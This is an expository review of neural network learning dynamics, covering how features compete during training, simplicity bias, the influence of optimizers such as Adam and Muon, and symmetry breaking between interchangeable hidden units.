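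The random seed can determine which attention head grows first without changing what the network learns first. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear attention on a regression task in which each input contains its own worked examples. A head's weight *v* grows at a rate proportional to λ²*v*², where λ is the variance of the data along the direction the head learns. The heads learn one at a time, each picking up the highest-variance direction that remains. If two heads exchange roles, the network computes the same function.

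The theory of Zhang and colleagues has exceptions. In a two-layer tanh network with small initial weights, the weights at first grow along the strongest direction, but the network need not approach a one-unit saddle afterwards. Large random initial weights usually prevent saddle-to-saddle learning. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks, though some deeper networks in their simulations also learned in steps.

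*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses the start of training in deep networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and set negative ones to zero. Near zero, the weights settle into a fixed direction and then grow along it. With two layers, their overall size grows exponentially. With more layers, the approximation that holds near zero predicts infinite size after a finite time, and with three layers, halving the initial size doubles that time. These are the same growth laws as in the two-feature model. In the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one, so each transmits mainly a single pattern. The proof stops at the first saddle, and Bantzis and colleagues conjecture the rest of the sequence.

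In the two-feature model, an early feature leaves nothing for a later one to learn, but in other cases it can speed up a later feature that depends on it. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves that two-layer networks learn a class of functions in steps, and conjectures that training time depends on the function's "leap", the largest number of new inputs that the network must combine at once. The function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ has a leap of 1, because a network can learn *x*₁ first and then build the product on it. The product alone has a leap of 2 and is harder to learn.

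### Why shared pathways win

Besides strength and initial size, a network's wiring can também create an early lead, as Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) show in *The Neural Race Reduction*. They study gated deep linear networks, in which switches open different pathways for different inputs. Each pathway is linear, but the switching lets the whole network compute nonlinear functions. A version with four pathways learned exclusive-or, which no linear network can compute, and its learning curve closely followed that of an ordinary ReLU network.

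The main example is a routing task. A network receives an item from one of *M* input domains and has to describe it in one of *M* output domains, like a translator working between *M* languages. Each domain has its own input or output weights, but the network can either pass all *M*² routes through a common hidden layer or use a separate hidden pathway for each route. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared one works on routes left out of training.

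Each route through a weight adds a term to its gradient. If *P* routes use the same hidden pathway and the network trains on all *M*² routes, the equations for one mode of strength *S* are

τ d*B*₁/d*t* = (√*P*/*M*²) *B*₁*B*₂ (*S* − *B*₁²*B*₂*D*)

τ d*B*₂/d*t* = (*P*/*M*²) *B*₁² (*S* − *B*₁²*B*₂*D*),

where *B*₁ is the size of the input and output weights, *B*₂ is the size of the hidden weights, and *D* is the variance of the input. With ten domains on each side, *P* is 100 for a fully shared pathway and 1 for a dedicated one. At equal weights, the shared pathway's hidden weights grow 100 times as fast, and its input and output weights 10 times as fast. It removes most of the error before the dedicated pathways have grown much. Such a large difference in speed leaves little room for the seed to change the winner.

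The advantage shrinks when training covers fewer routes. In simulations with ten domains, shared pathways dominated reliably once training included about 40% of the routes. Saxe and colleagues then built larger tasks from rotated images and reordered labels, with 1,600 routes for small colour photographs and 10,000 for handwritten digits. In these tasks too, training on about 40% of the routes was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the rest.

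The result also depends on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights fitted the trained routes just as well but failed on the untrained ones. They were in the lazy regime, so the domains never developed shared internal features.

Saxe and colleagues chose the gates in these experiments by hand, so the results show which of the given pathways wins. An ordinary network also has to develop its pathways during training, and the equations do not describe that process.

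### Two streams of input

Competition between features is easier to see in networks that combine different kinds of data, such as images and sound, because each kind has its own set of weights. These networks can rely on one kind and neglect the other even when both are useful, a tendency called unimodal bias.

The place where the streams merge has a large effect, as a small change to the two-feature model shows. Let each feature pass through *k* layers of its own, with a common weight *a*ᵢ, and then let both pass through *m* shared layers, each with weight *c*. The separate weights now grow at the rate

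d*a*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ*r* *c*^*m* *a*ᵢ^(*k*−1).

The factor *rc*^*m* is the same for both features, so it changes the speed of learning but not the relation between them, which depends only on *k*. If the streams merge after one layer, a difference of 0.001 between their weights stays at 0.001, however many shared layers follow. If they merge after three, the outcome is winner-take-all. The number of unshared layers therefore matters more than the total depth. In more general theory for deep linear networks, too, the deeper the layer at which the streams merge, the longer the network uses only one of them.

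Whether the neglected stream is late or lost depends on how much error remains for it. Take a two-layer linear network whose streams A and B meet only at the output. Let σ_A and σ_B be the covariances of the two inputs with the target, with σ_A the larger, and let ε be the initial size of the weights. Stream A then takes a time of about log(1/ε)/σ_A to learn. Stream B has meanwhile grown more slowly, and from then on it learns only from the error that A leaves behind. If σ′_B is the covariance of B with that error, the ratio of the two learning times is

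*t*_B/*t*_A = 1 + (σ_A − σ_B)/σ′_B.

For example, let the target be the sum of two inputs with variances 1 and 0.5. If the inputs are independent, stream B takes twice as long to learn as stream A. If their covariance is 0.5, B takes three times as long as A, and at 0.6 about 4.6 times as long. The more the streams overlap, the less error A leaves for B to reduce. When A explains everything B could, σ′_B is zero and the network never learns B.

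This can happen even when A and B don't overlap in the real world. A network with more weights than it needs may fit every training example from stream A alone, including random errors in the labels. That leaves no training signal for B, even though B would have improved predictions on new data. The bias is then permanent, whereas a network that can't fit everything from A will eventually learn to use B.

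A network does not always learn the more informative stream first. In the example with independent inputs, A accounts for two-thirds of the variance of the target. Recording B in units that make its values three times larger raises its covariance with the target from 0.5 to 1.5, above that of A. The network then learns B first because B is more available, even though the information in both streams is unchanged and A is still more predictive.

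Trained nonlinear networks show similar neglect. *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers* (2021) considers networks that add the outputs of two separate streams. The streams affect each other's training only through the combined output, so the loss can become small while the weaker stream is barely trained. In the paper's video experiments, jointly trained video encoders reached at most 40% accuracy by themselves, even on the training data.

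*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) studied three models that look for defects in colour images and depth maps. It tracked how much each input stream learned using Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights. The streams learned similar amounts when trained separately, but one suppressed the other when they were trained together, so poor data in the suppressed stream can't always explain the imbalance. Helping that stream early in training, without weakening the other, prevented the imbalance. This is consistent with early leads growing, but it doesn't identify the growth law.

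The seed may also affect which stream a network underuses. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves, for nonlinear networks that merge their streams late, that joint training can do worse than training on the best single stream. In its theory, the winning stream depends partly on how well each stream matches the random initial weights. This resembles the three-layer model, where the product of strength and initial weight determines the winner.

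A stream can also collapse for other reasons. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces the problem to neurons in the merging layers that respond to features from several streams at once, which entangles those features. And it is hard to tell from a finished model why it neglects a stream. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) found that two language models that accept video and sound, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3n, made much the same errors on video with sound as on video alone. This pattern could come from a race during training or from training data in which video was more useful.

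### What the linear models leave out

In a ReLU network, the weights determine which units respond to which examples, so the pathways shift during training, whereas in the linear models they stay fixed. Features in a trained network also share many units, so a weight that grows because of one feature may also strengthen another. The two-feature model rules this out by giving each feature its own chain. An ordinary three-layer linear network has no such separate chains, because its first layer feeds into every unit in the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect its second layer to separate directions in the data, as a two-layer linear network does, rather than individual units.

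Many current networks, including transformers, also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A simple layer with weight *a* then multiplies its signal by 1 + *a* instead of *a*. When *a* is near zero, this factor is near 1, so small weights in one layer no longer block learning in the next. Self-amplifying growth can still occur inside a block with several weights in a row. *L* in the model is therefore the number of small weights that multiply one another, and a network with 100 layers may have a much smaller effective *L*.

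The equations above describe plain gradient descent, and a different optimizer can remove the advantage of being ahead. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all the directions in the update have about the same size. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon makes all the modes grow at the same speed, whatever their strength or current size. Weak modes then finish first because they have less far to grow.

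Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the routing task with plain gradient descent on small batches and with the simplified Muon. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The one trained with gradient descent found the shared solution and handled routes absent from training, while the one trained with Muon memorized the trained routes separately and failed on the others. The advantage of shared pathways therefore comes partly from gradient descent.

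Gangavarapu and colleagues report a milder effect from sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at a nearby point with higher loss. In their attention model, it made the learning times of different features more similar. They imitated this effect with ordinary optimizers by repeating or varying the examples that a small model learned late. Language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way, improved by up to 18% in relative terms on mathematical reasoning. The improvement doesn't confirm the theory, since extra training on hard examples could help for other reasons.

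The optimizer can also change which of two redundant features a network uses. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position identified the digit, so either the pixel or the shape was enough to classify the image. On test images where the two indicated different digits, the network trained with gradient descent used the shape more often, and the one trained with Muon used the pixel more often. On digits without the pixel, gradient descent did better when the pixel added in training had been faint, and Muon did better when it had been bright.

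## Simplicity bias: which kind of feature usually wins

Gradient starvation and self-amplifying growth help whichever feature gets ahead early, so neither explains which feature that will be. In most experiments it is the simpler one, but researchers disagree about what "simple" means. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus among the definitions in use, of which five are common:

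- Few linear pieces. A feature is simple if a boundary made of few straight pieces can separate the classes with it.
- Low frequency. Gradual changes across an image are simple and fine detail is complex. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures simplicity bias as the share of a classifier's sensitivity that falls on the low-frequency part of the image.
- Low-order statistics. Correlations between pairs of pixels are simple, and patterns that appear only in larger groups of pixels are complex.
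- Short description. A feature is simple if a short program can compute it.
- Low-dimensional projection. A network is simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs.

Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions, such as parity. Suppose eight bits of a 16-bit string matter, and the label is 1 when an odd number of those eight are 1. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, so 14 bits are enough to specify which ones matter, and the function has a short description. The label also depends on a single direction in input space, the number of 1s among those eight bits.

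The same function is complex by the other three definitions. The label flips each time the count goes up by one, so a classifier needs eight thresholds along that direction. Changing any relevant bit changes the label, which is the counterpart of high frequency. In random strings, the label is independent of any seven of the eight bits, so low-order statistics are useless for predicting it.

A texture experiment supports the definition based on statistics. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) trained a two-layer network to tell small patches of cotton from patches of lace. A Fourier transform splits each patch into amplitudes, which reflect low-order statistics, and phases, which reflect higher-order ones. As training went on, accuracy on test patches with swapped phases fell behind accuracy on the original patches, so the network had used the amplitudes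 first and learned to use the phases later.

### Scrambling one feature at a time

The best-known evidence for simplicity bias uses the first definition. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) generated examples with 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. The simplest feature is linear. Its values lie between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. The other 49 features are "5-slabs", in which the classes occupy five alternating bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds. A random rotation then mixes all the features across the input dimensions.

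They also made an image version by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. The digit is the simple feature, but the photograph also predicts the class well. An image network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

To find out which features a trained network relied on, Shah and colleagues replaced one feature's value in each test example with its value from a randomly chosen example. This kept the values realistic but removed their information about the label. They then measured how well the network ranked one class above the other, using a score called AUC, which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

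Scrambling the linear feature lowered the score to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slabs left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a network with 2,000 hidden units did not use the slabs even when there were 249 of them. Four standard image networks likewise relied on the digit and did not use the photograph. Networks trained without the linear feature used the slabs to reach 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

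*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) replicated the image result, with accuracy falling to about 48% when the digits were scrambled and staying at 99.9% when the photographs were scrambled. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect within single images, where a few low-frequency components dominate learning. It also reports that a network can learn from the fine detail once the training images no longer contain those components.

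Shah and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay, other optimizers and other activation functions did not remove the bias. Adversarial training, which uses examples altered to cause errors, made the networks somewhat more robust because they combined several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones. Combinations of independently trained networks also used none of the slabs, so changing the seed did not change which kind of feature the networks used on these data.

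The bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, a tenth of the examples had random values near zero on the linear feature, so that feature could predict at most 95% of the labels. The other features were 7-slabs, which predicted all the labels. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached 100% on test data, but with the noisy linear feature present they did not use the slabs and reached only about 95%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

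Gradient starvation alone cannot explain this result, because the linear feature does not resolve the ambiguous examples, so they continue to produce gradient. The networks classified 98–99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they had apparently memorized most of the ambiguous ones. Puli and colleagues found that their linear model also combined an imperfect predictor with memorized exceptions.

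### Features that a network represents but does not use

The scrambling test measures only what affects the output. A network could still carry information about the photograph in its inner layers, and two later studies tested for this.

Yunis trained a small fully connected network on the stacked images. Swapping the digits between classes reversed nearly all its answers, while swapping the photographs changed almost none. He then trained new networks in rounds, each time blocking the weights from using the three strongest directions in every weight matrix from the earlier rounds. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of the images. These networks relied on the photographs only because the method had blocked the directions that detect digits.

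A linear classifier trained on the middle layers of five early-round networks told cars from trucks 65% of the time. For late-round networks the figure was 69%, with a spread of about four points, so the improvement is uncertain. Yunis notes that both figures are probably too high because the classifier was almost as large as the original network.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of hidden information. In their version of the data, the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. They reported the network's accuracy on its worst combination of digit and photograph. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), this was 0.81%, so the network followed the digit almost every time the two disagreed. When they then retrained only the last layer on data in which all the combinations were equally common, the worst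 accuracy rose to 71%.

The inner layers therefore contained a good deal of information about the photograph that the original output did not use. This is consistent with the finding of Shah and colleagues, who tested the output. Training may not have created the information, since even layers with random weights pass on some of what they receive.

### Proofs for two-layer networks

Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias occurs in a simplified version of their data, with one linear feature, one 3-slab and many noise inputs. In the 3-slab, one class has the value 0 and the other has −1 or +1. If −1 and +1 are equally common, both classes average 0, so early in training the gradient pushes strongly towards the linear feature and hardly at all towards the slab. After a fixed number of steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and its weights on the slab have barely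 changed. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and hinge loss.

Longer training does not necessarily make a network use the slab feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) assume that the input coordinates are independent of one another within each class and that only one coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, leaving a gap of at least 1 on each side of zero. The network is infinitely wide and trains in the rich regime on cross-entropy. They show that if training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on that one coordinate, no matter how many others could classify the data perfectly with a curved boundary.

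That final network is a maximum-margin solution, even though Shah and colleagues remark that using every feature would give a larger margin. Both statements can hold because the word "margin" has a different meaning in each. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from an example to the boundary, whereas Morwani and colleagues mean the smallest logit margin on any example when the size of the weights is fixed. Extra features can increase the distance, but using their weights for the linear feature instead gives a larger logit margin.

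Both proofs need a feature that separates the classes with one threshold. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) drop this requirement in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They start from very small weights and use infinitely small training steps and a slightly smoothed ReLU. At first the network's output is close to zero, so all examples have about equal weight in the gradient and the hidden units develop independently. A unit grows faster the more closely its response matches the labels, averaged over the data, so units aligned with the best-matching directions soon dominate the network.

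These directions depend only on the data, not on the seed or the number of units. The seed could still leave a direction with no unit near it, but the chance of this falls exponentially with width. If a network has a 10% chance of missing a direction, one twice as wide has about a 1% chance.

Tsoy and Konstantinov's proof for the end of training covers only data that resemble exclusive-or. It assumes that a matching network with four units converges, which they checked by experiment. Simplicity bias becomes stronger in this late stage, so they suggested that networks trained to a very small loss are harder to adapt to new tasks. Experiments with stacked digits and photographs supported this.

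### Trading predictivity for availability

In Shah and colleagues' datasets, a simple feature wins even when it predicts slightly worse. Hermann and colleagues measured how large such a disadvantage can be. Their main experiments use artificial data with two hidden numbers. One is a "core" feature that predicts 90% of the labels, and the other is an amplified "shortcut" that predicts at most 90%.

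After training each network, Hermann and colleagues tested it on 900 inputs covering a grid of values for the two features. The reliance score is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Because the features are correlated, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. They therefore subtracted that classifier's score from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias.

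When both features predicted 90% of the labels, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut predicted 85% of the labels and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones, and one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a clear bias. All these results are averages over ten runs, so they do not show how often individual runs had the opposite result.

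The paper also derives how much extra amplification makes up for lower predictivity. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature needs only 1.24 times the amplification of the other to have more influence. A feature that is right 60% of the time (μ = 0.25) needs about five times the amplification of the 90% feature.

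This rule gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It applies to the lazy regime, assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the exact ReLU formula with an approximation. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure of sensitivity. By the same measure, linear networks have no bias, but the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied on a larger and less reliable input, so the theorem does not show that linear models are safe in general.

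In images, a feature's availability can depend on visible properties such as its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each picture and used the colour of each shape to represent one feature. A standard image network relied more on the circle when it covered more pixels, even if its colour predicted the label less well. In photographs of land birds and water birds, the network relied on the background much more than an ideal classifier would, even though the bird itself predicted 99% of the labels. Removing parts of the background or its colour made the network better at recognizing birds in unusual surroundings.

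Paren tested the same trade-off with parities, which are much harder to learn than amplified numbers. A parity over more bits is less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive. He compared a fully connected network with a small transformer and averaged at least five runs for each setting. The transformer performed better with noisy labels, while the fully connected network performed better with long parities. However, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

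In one experiment, five weak parities each predicted 60% of the labels and a strong one predicted all of them. With 8,000 training examples and weak parities of four or six bits, both networks failed to use the strong parity once it was ten bits long. With two-bit weak parities, they failed only when the strong parity reached 14 bits. This is surprising because two-bit parities are more available and should be stronger competitors. One possible reason is that shorter weak parities leave the network fewer input bits for memorizing the training examples.

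With enough data, a network can learn to use the more predictive feature even when another is more available. When Paren combined an eight-bit parity, which predicted 85% of the labels, with another parity of varying length and predictivity, both networks learned to use the more predictive one in every case with at least 80,000 examples. With that many examples, relying on the less predictive parity would have left thousands of exceptions to memorize.

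### Optimizers change the bias

Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move almost as fast as weights with large ones, which should help weaker features. On the stacked images, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam raised the worst-case accuracy from 0.81% to 14%, and from 71% to 85% after retraining the last layer. These gains were much larger than the spread between runs, which was about three points or less. Adam therefore weakened the bias, but the network still followed the digit in most conflicts.

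They also proved that gradient descent and a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learn different boundaries on simpler data. One class forms a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent. With gradient descent, all the hidden units align with the horizontal direction, so the boundary is straight. With the simplified Adam, some units turn diagonally, so the boundary bends. A unit's random starting direction determines whether it turns up or down, but a wide network has many units of each kind.

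The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. The gradient of a linear loss never shrinks, however well the network classifies an example, so gradient starvation cannot cause the straight boundary. Simplicity bias and starvation are therefore separate effects, though they often occur together.

The advantage of the bent boundary was small on ordinary test data, about 0.3 percentage points in one experiment, but larger when the data changed. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on a digit task where a coloured patch also gave the answer, then reversed the patch colours at test time. The network trained with Adam scored 86%, compared with 67% for SGD.

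Dragutinović and colleagues dispute that SGD is generally worse when the training data contain a misleading shortcut. In their experiment with digits and a pixel that indicated the label, whether SGD or Muon did better depended on the pixel's brightness. SGD learned the stronger feature first, which at moderate brightness was the digit. Muon learned both features at once, so it had already begun to rely on the pixel by the time its accuracy on digits without the pixel peaked.

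An optimizer that treats features more equally therefore helps only if the misleading feature is the stronger one, and even then it sometimes fails. Yunis also trained his network on the stacked images with Muon, and the network still did not use the photographs.

### Learning speed or parameter volume

In the proofs for two-layer networks, simple features win because the network learns them sooner, which reduces the error that would have driven the learning of complex ones. The saddle-to-saddle theory gives a similar account of deeper networks. Another explanation is that simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so a network that fits the data is likely to compute a simple function regardless of how its weights were found.

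For example, the sign of a single unit's output can represent 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs that are each +1 or −1. Exclusive-or is one of the two it can't represent. If the unit's two weights and its bias are drawn at random from the same bell-shaped distribution, each of the six functions that ignore at least one input comes up in 10.8% of draws. Each of the other eight, such as "both inputs are +1", depends on both inputs and comes up in 4.4% of draws.

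Valle-Pérez and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this kind of imbalance explains why large networks generalize well. According to Paren's summary, Scimeca and colleagues found that weight settings that produce functions with short descriptions are especially common, and Mingard and colleagues concluded in 2025 that networks have a built-in Occam's razor. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings that even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, partly because of activation functions such as ReLU. Teney and colleagues have since designed activation functions that favour complex functions instead.

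Paren's parities provide evidence for both explanations. Both networks learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, and classified new strings correctly. Many other functions fit those examples, so the networks must favour parity over memorization. The volume account predicts this because parity has a short description.

But the transformer failed on parities of 12 bits or more when each of its 10,000 training steps used fresh examples. Fresh examples rule out more of the wrong functions without changing how much of the weight space computes parity. Volume therefore cannot explain the failure, and Paren attributes it to slower optimization. The differences between SGD, Adam and Muon also suggest that volume is not the only cause, because the optimizer does not affect how many weight settings compute a given function.

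The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to draw weights at random and keep only the settings that fit the training data. This procedure doesn't learn one feature before another, so if the networks it kept still relied on the simple feature, volume would be enough to explain the bias. Random weights almost never fit a large dataset, so the test is only practical for very small problems.

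Changing the size of the initial weights is a more practical test. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged, so each classification rule keeps its share of the random draws. If volume alone decided the winner, networks would adopt the same features at every initial size. If speed matters, small initial weights should strengthen the bias, because they give a fast-growing feature more time to pull ahead. In the routing task of Saxe and colleagues, networks with small and large initial weights found different solutions. But that network had to produce exact values, which change when the weights are scaled, so the result favours speed without ruling out volume.

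## Symmetry breaking: how small initial differences become different solutions

Simplicity bias can determine which feature a network learns when one is simpler than another. If two features or hidden units are interchangeable, the outcome depends on small random differences. The simplest case is a pair of identical hidden units.

### Why identical units stay identical

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden units, *f*(**x**) = *g*(**w**₁·**x**) + *g*(**w**₂·**x**), where *g* is an S-shaped function. With squared error, gradient descent changes the weights of unit *i* in proportion to

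*g*′(**w**ᵢ·**x**) (*y* − *f*(**x**)) **x**,

where *y* is the correct output. The input **x** and the error *y* − *f*(**x**) are the same for both units. Only the slope *g*′(**w**ᵢ·**x**) can differ, and if **w**₁ = **w**₂ it is the same too. Both units then get the same update and are still identical at the next step, and at every step after that. The network has two units but can compute only twice the output of one.

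More data would not separate two identical units, and neither would a different data order, because both units always receive the same example at the same time. Noise can separate them only if it affects each unit differently, as dropout does. Networks start from random weights partly so that their units differ from the beginning.

### The symmetric plateau

Even when the initial weights differ, training can make the units more alike before it makes them different. *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines* (Saad and Solla, 1995) analysed this effect in a "student" network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with the same structure. The student units first learn what the teacher units have in common, so they become nearly identical and the error almost stops falling. After this plateau, each student unit comes to match a different teacher unit, which researchers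 call specialization.

Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, followed this process with two student units and two teacher units. At the start, each student unit had an overlap of 0.01 with one teacher unit and none with the other. Gradient descent brought the student close to a saddle point at which its two units are identical. The student stayed there for a long time before its units separated, and each then matched the teacher unit it had initially overlapped with.

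The plateau was longer when the teacher units were more alike. Its length was roughly proportional to one over the cube of the angle between their weights, so halving the angle made it about eight times as long. The optimizer also affects how long the symmetry lasts. Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the output, had almost no plateau when the steps were small enough.

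In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari described a more general source of plateaus. If the hidden unit of a trained one-unit network is copied, and its output weight *v* is divided between the copies as λ*v* and (1 − λ)*v*, the new network computes the same function for every λ. Its gradient is zero along this whole line of settings. Some parts of such a line can attract nearby weights, while others let them escape. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) notes that the attracting parts draw in a set of starting points with nonzero volume, so training from a random start can end up there. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the same construction can produce local minima in deep networks, but that the conditions for this become hard to meet as networks get wider and deeper, and that it produces saddle points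 when they are not met.

### A minimal equation for the choice

Let *x* be the difference between two interchangeable units. Swapping the units changes the sign of *x* but nothing else, so the equation for its growth cannot contain a constant or an *x*² term. The simplest equation that lets a small difference grow and then level off is

d*x*/d*t* = *mx* − *x*³.

If *m* is negative, any difference dies out. If *m* is positive, *x* = 0 becomes an unstable resting point, and the stable points are +√*m* and −√*m*. The sign of *x*(0) determines which one the system reaches. While *x* is small, the cubic term has little effect and *x* grows about as e^(*mt*), so the system takes a time of order ln(1/|*x*(0)|)/*m* to move away from zero.

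For *m* = 1 and *x*(0) = 0.001, *x* is only 0.02 at time 3 and 0.15 at time 5, but it reaches 0.71 at time 6.9 and 0.99 at time 9. Starting from −0.001 gives the same values with a minus sign. Starting from 0.000001 delays the same rise by 6.9 time units. A smaller initial difference therefore lengthens the plateau but doesn't make the final outcome less extreme.

The same calculation roughly shows how the length of plateaus depends on the number of inputs, *N*. Two random directions in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.03 for a thousand inputs and 0.001 for a million. So going from a thousand to a million inputs only about doubles the logarithm in the escape time.

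A very small network follows this equation exactly. It multiplies its input of 1 twice by the same weight *x*, and the correct output is *m*. With the loss (*m* − *x*²)²/4, gradient descent in very small steps gives d*x*/d*t* = *mx* − *x*³. Both final weights, √*m* and −√*m*, produce the output *m*, so in this case the random start affects the final weight but not the function the network learns.

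The equation describes a gradual change from identical to different units as *m* passes through zero. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl and Schlösser found such a gradual transition for two hidden units as the training set grew, but an abrupt one for three or more. With more than two units, symmetry no longer rules out every quadratic term, so the minimal equation may not apply. But *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) reports a continuous transition in a network with a million hidden units.

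### Exclusion or coexistence

Competition between two species follows a similar pattern. In the standard Lotka–Volterra model, which Charret, Louzada and Costa (2018), in *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations*, take as their starting point, the population sizes *N*₁ and *N*₂ obey

d*N*₁/d*t* = *N*₁(*r*₁ − α₁₁*N*₁ − α₁₂*N*₂)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *N*₂(*r*₂ − α₂₁*N*₁ − α₂₂*N*₂).

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the growth rates, α₁₁ and α₂₂ measure how much each species limits itself, and α₁₂ and α₂₁ measure how much each limits the other. Suppose the equations have an equilibrium at which both populations are positive. If α₁₁α₂₂ > α₁₂α₂₁, the species coexist there whatever their starting numbers. If α₁₁α₂₂ < α₁₂α₂₁, the equilibrium is a saddle, and the starting numbers determine which species dies out. Without such an equilibrium, the same species generally survives whatever the starting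 numbers, and the other dies out.

If two identical species have growth rate 0.8, self-limitation 0.5 and mutual limitation 0.7, one excludes the other because the product of the mutual limitations (0.49) exceeds the product of the self-limitations (0.25). Near the balanced state, the difference between the populations grows at a rate of 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.13, which corresponds to *m*. A lead of 0.001 takes about 52 time units to reach order 1.

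The two-layer model of redundant features follows the same equations, with *r*ᵢ = 2*s*ᵢ and αᵢⱼ = 2*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ. Both products then equal 4*s*₁²*s*₂², so the model lies on the boundary between coexistence and exclusion. Two equally strong features, which share one error, therefore kept the same ratio throughout training.

### Circles in modular addition

The clearest experiment on a tie between many features uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add modulo 59. Each network represents an integer by 128 trainable numbers, called its embedding. To add two integers, it passes both embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 units.

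A network can solve this task by placing the integers on a circle and adding angles. A circle of frequency *k* puts the integer *t* at the point (cos(2π*kt*/59), sin(2π*kt*/59)), so consecutive integers are *k*/59 of a turn apart. Because 59 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 29 gives each integer its own place. Multiplying every integer by the same nonzero number modulo 59 turns one circle into another without changing the rules of addition. The 29 circles are therefore equally strong and available, apart from chance differences in the initial weights and in which sums the training set contains.

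Ding and colleagues used a Fourier transform to divide the embedding into these circles and measured the size, or signal, of each. At the start, all the frequencies had roughly similar signals. After training, only three to five still had a large signal, and the signals of the others had shrunk almost to zero.

To measure how much the initial embedding matters, one study kept it fixed while training 50 networks with different hidden-layer weights and training sets, and repeated this for ten embeddings. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which that frequency survived. Because this correlation is based on averages over many runs, it overstates how predictable a single run is. The same embedding could lead to different surviving frequencies, and the frequency with the largest initial signal did not always survive.

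Ding and colleagues also measured how the gradient and weight decay together changed each frequency's signal during the first few training steps. Frequencies whose signals shrank less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and this early change separated surviving from vanishing frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because, if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is right 86% of the time. The paper does not give such a baseline or say whether the classifier's data contained equal numbers of both groups.

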